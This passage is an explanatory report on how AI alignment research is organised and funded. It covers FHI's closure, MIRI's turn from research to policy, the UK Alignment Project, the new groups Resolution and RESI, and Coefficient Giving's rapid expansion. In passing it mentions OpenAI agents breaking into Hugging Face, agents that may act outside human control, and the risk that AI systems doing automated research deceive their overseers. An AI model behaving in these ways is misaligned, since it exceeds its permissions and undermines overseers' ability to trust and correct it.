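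Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew more attention. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build AI that could improve itself. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, not on alignment, so his departure is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its safety researchers. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that, more unusually, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view that the companies might be heading for catastrophe.

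*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, by the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some left because they feared losing control of the technology, while others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. Several complained that leaders listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. Eight people who left and agreed to an interview are not a representative sample of the staff.

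Staff who stay may also find it hard to speak openly. Until the news site Vox exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The threat still helps to explain why Kahn's sources on the missing compute would not give their names.

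The best answer to Bengio is that the companies will keep building models even if their most careful employees resign, and that their replacements may worry less. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. He treats this as fatalism, but it could equally be a correct judgement about what one person can change. Much depends on whether insiders can stop anything, and the Superalignment team could not even get the compute it had been promised.

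Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Anthropic raised several hundred times as much in November. Researchers who move to a non-profit can publish unwelcome results without a manager's approval, but they may have to work with much weaker models. That is a serious loss for someone building monitors that read a frontier model's internal activity, but it matters less to someone like Benton, whose new job is to judge the companies from outside.

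## The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI: two early independent institutes

Years before AI companies had alignment teams, two small institutes were studying the dangers of very capable AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the University of Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is an American non-profit. Neither had products to release or shareholders to satisfy. Yet Oxford closed FHI in April 2024 while donors were still willing to fund it, and MIRI now does very little alignment research, even though it has no parent institution.

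### A guest of the philosophy faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started FHI in 2005 with enough money from James Martin to pay a few people for three years. Martin, a computing entrepreneur, had given Oxford more than £70 million. Bostrom wanted to study what might destroy or transform humanity, which few academic funders would pay for. Anders Sandberg, one of his first recruits, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). By his figures, the Oxford school that Martin funded supplied 60 per cent of FHI's income up to 2016, the insurer Amlin 20 per cent, and private donors the rest.

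This income partly determined what the institute studied. An EU grant paid for work on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and Amlin paid for a study of the risks insurers run by all relying on the same models. Sandberg quotes an early complaint that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing work that was less relevant.

AI became one of FHI's main subjects more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

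After the book's success, money was no longer scarce. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the foundation's grants totalled over $20 million by July 2022. Sandberg describes this money as unrestricted, so it was core funding.

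Bostrom chose people carefully and then mostly left them alone. They did not have to teach, held few planning meetings and could set up their own research groups. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg is proud of the loose style but admits that FHI "somewhat failed" to organise itself differently as it grew to a peak of about 40 staff.

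### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, with occasional negotiated exceptions. Because staff were on short contracts, the freeze slowly closed the institute. If an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, cannot recruit, and extends 30 per cent of the contracts as they end, it will have 12 people left after three years.

By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk. The departures included a planned one in 2021, when FHI's largest team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

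Donors could not help much. A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent, and when another donor offered to expand a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account, even though both the funder and the university had already approved it. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later, whereas FHI needed to change topics and recruit quickly. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reported that he also complained of a "pressure to conform".

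The university has said much less. Its public statement praised FHI's contribution and said that Oxford regularly reviews how it organises research. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that the university told Bostrom it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Sandberg's report gives this some support, attributing the unspent grant partly to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring. FHI had also outgrown the faculty that housed it. But a shortage of administrators doesn't explain why the faculty stopped fundraising that might have paid for more of them.

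FHI was difficult for Oxford to host. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." In one case the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which its own staff said was badly received. Sandberg concedes that they neglected university politics. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes him comparing Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

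FHI depended heavily on its founder as well. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023, Bostrom published an email with racist remarks that he had sent in 1996, and apologised for it. The university suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Staff could not find out whether FHI would survive, because the university considered that a matter for the director. In August, the investigators accepted his apology as sincere. Oxford told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, but his suspension had left FHI with nobody able to negotiate for it during seven months of a crisis.

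Senior staff had discussed appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI's staff had listed "administrative headwinds" among the threats to the institute as early as 2019. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

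Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group that had survived in the same faculty. That institute has since closed too, at the end of July 2025, so it is no longer a good example of how FHI could have lasted. Its announcement gave no reason for the closure.

### What outlived the institute

FHI's researchers and research topics outlasted the institute. Jan Leike worked there before helping to develop the method of training on human feedback that every major language model now uses, and he later helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team. Owain Evans helped create a test of whether models tell the truth. Toby Ord and several others moved to Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no tie to the university. In its closing statement, FHI noted that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now work on topics that had once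 barely survived in a single philosophy department.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for big-picture thinking about AI, but with different staff. This suggests the faculty objected to the organisation more than to its subject.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. *Superintelligence* may also have encouraged the people it was meant to warn. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and Ough wonders whether such executives would have been as alert to AI's power without it. Ough also thinks others would have founded the study of AI governance without FHI, though later and with fewer trained researchers.

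### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI began with almost the opposite of its present purpose. Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to create AI more intelligent than people as quickly as possible, because they assumed that more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe.

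Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, describes its later changes of direction in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and preventing human extinction. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker should reason and act. In 2017 it started a new alignment programme that relied more on engineering. MIRI also began keeping research private by default because it feared that publication might speed up the development of superhuman AI.

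In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 its leaders concluded that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, but were encouraged that politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were its "new top priority". By December, MIRI (2024) considered human extinction or something close to it extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

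A member of MIRI's communications staff, answering a question from the forum user Roko, said that 2024 had looked quiet from outside largely because MIRI was busy making the shift. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to the race to build superhuman AI, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international treaty.

MIRI's work in 2026 has been mostly of this kind. In June it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis (MIRI, 2026). It has since published memos for policymakers, including one that collects Chinese statements on international AI governance and another on agents that may soon be able to operate outside human control. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

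According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the organisation expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. It budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. It still supported "a small amount" of alignment research.

MIRI relied so heavily on one programme that it lost two years of direction when the programme failed. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. But it had reserves from large donations in 2020 and 2021, no donor had made its survival depend on the failed research, and no host institution could stop it from starting again. FHI, by contrast, had more successful ideas and a large grant but was not allowed to hire.

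MIRI also separated management from intellectual leadership, which FHI had only discussed. Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive in 2023, though Soares kept his seat on the board and Bourgon did not have one, according to *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*.

The founders' beliefs still strongly influence MIRI. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk, complained that Yudkowsky has reached the same conclusions as in 2008, even though today's AI is entirely different from the kind he described then. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on the kind of AI, only on how capable it is and how precisely anyone can set its goals. That answer is coherent, but it also means that even a large change in how developers build AI may do little to alter MIRI's central belief.

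### Telling drift from a decision

Almost any institution can describe its past drift as a decision once it knows how things turned out, so the order of events is better evidence than its own account. In a mission change, someone with authority announces a new purpose before most of the staff and money move, whereas in mission drift the official purpose is revised afterwards or not at all. Open dissent is also evidence of a mission change, because people can only object to a decision they know about.

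| MIRI's turn | Evidence of a decision | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 2003, from speeding up AI to making it safe | Yudkowsky's change of mind, as MIRI later told it | Mission change |
| About 2006, to building communities | Approximate dates and a general aim | Unclear |
| 2013, to mathematical theory | A stated aim of giving the new field a good start | Change of method |
| 2017, to engineering and private research | Leaders' statements, which outsiders could hardly check | Change of method |
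| 2023–24, to policy and communication | Published reasons, new teams and a recorded dissent | Mission change |

Board minutes and staff lists from the time could settle the unclear case. Outsiders had to rely on Soares's honesty about the private research. If he had said nothing in 2020, they could not have told whether the programme had failed or was just slow. A trusted reviewer with access to the unpublished work could have given donors an independent view.

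MIRI would probably dispute the last verdict. Bourgon says that its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well, and by that standard it has changed only its strategy. But that goal is broad enough to cover both building superhuman AI quickly and campaigning to stop it, so a donor who wants decades of alignment research needs a commitment to a narrower one.

FHI's turn to AI looks more like drift. A book chapter grew too long for its book, hiring followed, and none of the official goals that Sandberg lists from 2005 to 2020 mentions AI. Bostrom had said in 2006 that the research agenda would be "opportunistic", so the change broke no promise. Turning to AI was probably the best move FHI made, and a stricter rule against drift might have kept its researchers on the ethics of human enhancement.

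### When stopping is the right result

Closing an institute can be sensible once other people are doing its work. Sandberg writes that FHI "did not live past its time", and warns that old organisations can keep using money that new ones would spend better. Ord made a similar point in a eulogy, noting that FHI had far outlasted its original three years and that its offshoots were doing well. Independent institutes can also raise far more money now than they could in 2005.

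This is a good argument for closing FHI, but it doesn't justify how Oxford closed it. Sandberg also believes the institute could have achieved far more. A planned closure in 2020 could have moved whole teams elsewhere, as the governance team did on its own, instead of leaving researchers to depart one by one over the next four years.

The argument fits MIRI less well. Alignment research had grown elsewhere by 2024, but Bourgon wrote that most of it avoided the core difficulties. MIRI cut back its own research even though it believed that hardly anyone else was doing the part that mattered. Its stated reason is that the research would take too long unless governments first secured more time for it.

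At least one person involved in the strategy update disagreed, arguing in a dissenting note that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term and that it should do more technical work to support safety standards. A reader commenting on the update feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

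## The UK alignment team, Resolution and the donors behind independent research

The British government began funding technical alignment research while MIRI was turning away from it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies their dangers, launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. New backers had raised the total to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants.

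### Sixteen backers and one team

The project has sixteen backers, counting the institute. They include Canadian and Australian government institutes, British research agencies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total funding. An AI company has an interest in what alignment researchers find, but paying into a government fund probably gives it less influence than making grants directly.

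UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. At most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded, less than half the rate for new NIH projects in 2006, the worst year after the NIH's budget doubled. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

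Many of the winners came from outside the field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. Newcomers like these need advice from people who know alignment, and the institute's alignment team offered it throughout each project.

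The institute expected to open a second round in the summer. It later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, but one likely cause is that members of the team that ran the programme left mid-year. The project had sixteen backers and could survive the loss of any one of them, but they all relied on the same few people to choose and advise the researchers.

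### Why the researchers left

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before joining the government. In *Reflections on AISI* he says he left the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and calls it his favourite job so far. He remains an adviser and was looking for people to take over his work. Unlike FHI's staff, who complained about Oxford, he thinks friction with the rest of government has in many ways decreased, because officials give more freedom to a team that produces results.

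Irving also changed his mind about where alignment research can happen. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which had the models and the computers. He now considers that "a bad take". Some work needs a company's full access, but he thinks people inside companies come to believe only that work matters, partly because of groupthink.

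Two colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped him found the new organisation, and others followed. Pay may have been a factor, since the founders promise salaries well above those at universities and most non-profits, though none of them has given it as a reason for leaving. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation that now funds them, told Semafor that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

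The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and they keep early access to leading models and close contact with ministers' advisers and senior officials. Irving says its work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes just because talented people are doing independent research. The departing researchers could still do independent research elsewhere, but without the advantages of working inside government.

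### Several bets in one organisation

The new non-profit launched as Sequent and soon renamed itself Resolution. Its founders combined the British researchers with Timaeus, a small group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. One founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. Most of the staff will work in Berkeley, with others in London and Melbourne, and Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 people within two years of its launch.

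Its founders think AI companies mostly fix faults as they find them, and so end up with methods that work without anyone knowing when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superhuman system, they want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations nobody can control.

One possible reason would be a better scientific theory of how networks learn. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method becomes acceptably safe if it runs for long enough on enough data. In symbols, for a tolerable risk ε there must be some amount of training N such that

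P(unsafe behaviour after n units of training) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ N

Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then make real training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks. A theorem guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail, but engineers can use it to see which assumptions they most need to check.

The founders want several kinds of theorist in one building because each may be able to fill a gap in another's work. In debate, one approach to scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a less capable judge. Game theorists might show that honesty is the best strategy, but that doesn't help if ordinary training never leads the systems to adopt it. People who study learning could say whether it does. If the two groups worked in separate organisations and compared notes every six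 months, they would have only six exchanges in three years.

Irving admits that no single line of research is very likely to succeed. Suppose Resolution backs five, each with a 10 per cent chance. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

But the lines will share staff, software and some assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that automated research fails to help in time and all five fail with it. Each could then still have a 10 per cent chance overall, made up of no chance in the bad case and 20 per cent in the good one, but the chance of at least one success would fall to

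0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34 per cent

The portfolio is still much better than any single line, but its benefit depends on keeping the lines different, which becomes harder as they share more.

Resolution guards against uniformity mainly by giving a handful of research directors, who all report to Irving, wide autonomy over their topics, hiring and team culture. The list of topics is open and will depend on who joins, so the organisation should adapt to a shift in AI capabilities more easily than one with a fixed programme. Closing a director's programme when it isn't working will be harder. Howard Hughes investigators outperformed comparable scientists only after four or five years, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive sooner than that.

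Resolution is relying on automation to get results sooner. By late 2025, AI agents could write and run experiments well enough to be useful, and in 2026 they began to make real progress in mathematics. Resolution wants agents to do much of the experimental and mathematical work, while people choose the questions and catch the mistakes. Combining theory with experiments should help, since a wrong idea has to pass two different kinds of test.

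This plan brings back the problem of the student and the weaker teacher, because researchers would be judging work they could not easily have done themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis and colleagues, discusses this danger, which the founders take seriously. The founders are "not confident" that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research don't deliberately deceive them. Unlike an error in a proof, which may be easy to find, a badly chosen definition can waste a year before anybody notices.

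### Independence and one large cheque

Irving and his colleagues could have solved their problems with security and access to models by joining an AI company. They say they stayed outside partly because they "might need to yell". If all they find is evidence that alignment is very difficult, they can say so more loudly than they could from inside a company. They also think that companies' safety researchers have settled on too few approaches, and that people who join with a different plan tend to end up doing urgent work on current models. Anthropic's interpretability team is a fair example, since it now favours work that can help within 18 months.

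Resolution's independence is limited because it does not plan to train large models and will depend on companies for the most capable ones. Some companies may share them only with groups that have strong security, which is one reason the founders wanted an organisation large enough to afford it. Even then, a company might be reluctant to help researchers who had just declared its next model unsafe.

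Resolution had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, which supported FHI when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution $160 million. Resolution says $108 million of this is firm and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. If the organisation reached 80 staff and spent, say, $1 million a year on each, including compute, the full $160 million would last two years. The founders plan to seek at least ten times their initial target if automated research goes well. Resolution is therefore a large bet on the next few years, and whether it lasts for decades will depend on later funding decisions.

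Resolution may also hurt smaller groups. Experienced researchers are scarce, and the founders concede that they may be recruiting people who would otherwise have started their own organisations. They have no plans to train newcomers who still need a lot of guidance. The field already has far more applicants than mentors, and 40 to 80 well-paid senior posts could make the shortage of mentors worse. Resolution proposes to work closely with organisations that train people, share its software where security allows, and set aside a small part of the grant for researchers elsewhere.

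The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, started in August 2026 with a similar focus on theory but a more academic design. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. Goldwasser shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and advised the Alignment Project. The third founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute.

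RESI's founders take cryptography as their model. People repeatedly broke and repaired early codes until researchers defined security exactly and built systems that met those definitions under stated mathematical assumptions. The founders want to define safety in the same way, then find mechanisms whose guarantees engineers can check before deploying an AI system.

The obvious weak point in the comparison is that nobody has defined an AI system doing what people intend as exactly as cryptographers can define secrecy, which they do by describing what an eavesdropper must be unable to learn. RESI's founders would answer that finding such definitions is the work, and that cryptographers' definitions also seemed murky before someone wrote them down. Asked whether their approach is fast enough, they reply that "it has to be", though they admit that foundations take time to mature.

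RESI also plans to use AI tools throughout its research. Resolution wants permanent teams that work together every day, while RESI will have working groups with their own leaders and a steady stream of visitors, including people from AI companies. That should make it easier to change topics, though visitors may give RESI only part of their attention. The institute takes public donations through its host, the Edward Charles Foundation, according to the donation site Every.org's page *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*.

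### From $168 million to over a billion

The grant to Resolution is the largest that Coefficient has made for AI safety, but only part of a much bigger expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
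| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |

Coefficient's yearly total will have grown about sixfold in two years, or roughly 144 per cent a year. NIH's budget almost doubled over five years, growing about 14 per cent a year. Economists worried about the adjustment costs of NIH's growth, and those costs should be far higher at Coefficient's pace.

But money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts such grants in full when it approves them, as the word "committed" suggests, the researchers' spending will grow more slowly than the figures in the table. They would also have some money left if Coefficient stopped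 making new grants.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for hurrying. Its head of grantmaking for AI and biosecurity thinks that AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years, and that much useful work is urgent. The head is uncertain about this, but believes most of the work would be worth doing even if such AI takes longer to arrive. Coefficient also expects other donors to bring much more money soon. Organisations need time to recruit and plan, so it thinks a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years.

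The second argument can make even rapid growth look gradual. Suppose donors will give the field $3 billion a year by 2028. If Coefficient and others spend $400 million in 2026, researchers must manage a 7.5-fold increase in two years. If they spend $1 billion, funding only triples. Coefficient uses similar reasoning for global health in Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Under its models, smoothing funding over time is generally better, so it gives some of its own money earlier when it expects more funding later.

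If the new donors don't appear, the same policy will have the opposite effect. If total funding was going to settle at $500 million, a year at $1 billion would only have created a peak followed by a 50% cut, far worse than the squeeze after the NIH doubling.

Coefficient has also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute. This speed spares good researchers months of waiting, but it means fewer people have a chance to notice a bad idea. Coefficient still expects to reject many good proposals, and says its main constraint is now staff time.

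### The Future Fund

Alignment researchers have been through a sudden rise in funding before. In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, set up the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly far more. By September it had committed about $160 million, the same amount Coefficient has now promised to Resolution alone.

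In November FTX could not return its customers' deposits, which Bankman-Fried had misused, and it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers therefore lost money they had already planned around. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later tried to recover some of the grants others had received.

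Other donors filled part of the gap, according to *Longtermist Funders*, an online guide. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the fund gave about $7 million to AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in the first round of 2023 alone. The fund may have increased its giving for other reasons, but the field benefited from having a second wealthy donor whose fortune did not depend on FTX.

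The field has more donors now, though one still dominates. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists estimates for the main ones:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
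| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Some of these numbers are guesses based on public information, and the bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own. On these estimates, Coefficient's share of the five funders' giving falls from 76 to 58 per cent.

Economists sometimes measure concentration by the effective number of participants, 1/Σs², where s is each participant's share of the total. With five donors, the value ranges from 5 if they give equal amounts to nearly 1 if one gives almost all the money. For these five funders, the value rises from about 1.7 in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026. That is an improvement, but the formula doesn't account for links between donors, and several of them may soon depend on the same few companies.

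### When the donors own AI shares

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but much of the new money will come from shareholders in AI companies. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimated in May that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion when he spoke to Semafor. The estimate covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare, and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

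*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value the companies under scrutiny. Redwood, for example, which helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, relies largely on Coefficient's grants.

Anthropic's first week on the stock market showed how unstable this wealth can be. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*), which would have made the pledge worth about $150 billion. Five days later they fell as low as $75.61, reducing the pledge's value to about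 $102 billion, before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The $48 billion difference between the high and low values is nearly fifty times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

A temporary fall of that size would matter little to a founder who intends to give money away over many years. A long slump would matter more, because AI companies might cut their own alignment teams while their shareholders gave less to independent ones. Researchers would at least have more time if the slump came from stalled AI progress, but if it followed a serious accident, independent investigators would lose income when governments most needed them.

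Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest, since a report that a company's model is unsafe could lower the value of their shares. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less at stake in the companies' rivalry than others do. He also said he had no idea how much Anthropic's shareholders would give through Coefficient, because they are separate individuals. Their donations are therefore harder to plan around, but no single shareholder could end the funding.

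### Ways to spread the risk

Regranting, in which a donor gives money to other people to distribute, can support work that a single foundation overlooks. Resolution plans to do a little regranting, and the funding platform Manifund lets independent grantmakers act on their own judgement. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down may get support this way. But regranting doesn't protect researchers if the original donor runs out of money.

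Multi-year grants help with that if the donor can pay. The Future Fund's promises failed when FTX collapsed, so money that a donor transfers at the start, or places with an independent trustee, is much safer than money that is only announced. The $52 million that Resolution has yet to earn is less secure than the $108 million, though the conditions are reasonable if they keep Resolution from hiring people just to spend the money.

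New donors are the most complete solution if their wealth comes from different sources. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from people other than her and Moskovitz in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of its giving across all causes, which Berger (2026) puts at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Governments could provide even steadier money, but Britain's hesitation over a second Alignment Project shows that they also need staff to spend it.

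Donors who own AI shares can reduce the risk themselves by selling some early and holding the proceeds in cash or a broad range of investments. They would miss some of the gains if the shares rose, but a research group could rely on their promises through a crash. Most Anthropic employees will have to wait, because they cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring.

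## Proposals for a CERN for AI

Governments could fund alignment research without depending on the price of AI shares. The best-known proposal for doing this on a large scale is a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that many countries would pay for together. People use the name for at least four different institutions, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

### Four institutions with the same name

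The most modest proposal is a shared public computing centre where universities and small companies would run their own projects, much as physicists run experiments at CERN's accelerators. The European Union already has such centres, called AI factories, which must give privileged access to start-ups and smaller firms. Six more sites were selected in March 2025, bringing the total to thirteen, according to Agence Europe's *EU boosts its artificial intelligence development capacity through new AI factories*. Researchers could study alignment at such a centre, but nobody there would be responsible for making sure they did.

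Others want a European competitor to the leading American companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's resources in an AI research council, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", so that Europe could lead the world in AI innovation. Europe was far behind in 2024. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, the EU's eight shared supercomputers had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of that year.

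An international safety laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and share what it learned, without trying to sell products. Of the proposals for a CERN for AI, this version comes closest to a lasting institution for alignment research. The laboratory would still need frontier models to study, so it would have to train its own or persuade companies to provide them.

The most ambitious version is a single project in which countries and companies would build advanced AI together instead of racing one another. It would end the race only if the leading developers joined or stopped, so the United States and China would both have to accept it. The other three versions could start without either country.

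### The Centre for Future Generations plan

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out the most detailed plan so far. The proposed institution would combine the first three versions. Its mission would be to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. It should also strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start, and eventually be able to advance the capabilities of the world's leading systems.

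Alignment would fall mainly under foundational research, one of four research areas the Centre proposes. The other three would build large models, apply them to problems such as managing power grids, and develop hardware. Foundational research would receive at least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing, because the Centre expects money to shift towards work with quick results otherwise. A quarter is only an equal share among four areas, but if the rule covered a budget of €30 billion over three years, it would provide at least €2.5 billion a year, well above what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. An independent board could also check whether the researchers received their share, whereas nobody could check this for OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute.

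The research programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American military research agency now called DARPA. ARPA-style agencies hire talented programme managers, let them choose projects and end failing ones, and set a deadline for the whole programme. Under the Centre's plan, a new director would spend three months refining an idea with a panel of outside experts, who would then recommend whether to approve it. If it were approved, the director could award grants and choose partners with little interference for five to seven years. The Centre thinks that success in only one programme in ten might justify the cost.

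The Centre also wants systems engineers like those at Bell Labs, who would look for practical problems and connect the people working on different parts of them. The telephone network supplied many such problems at Bell Labs, whereas engineers at a new AI institution would have to find them.

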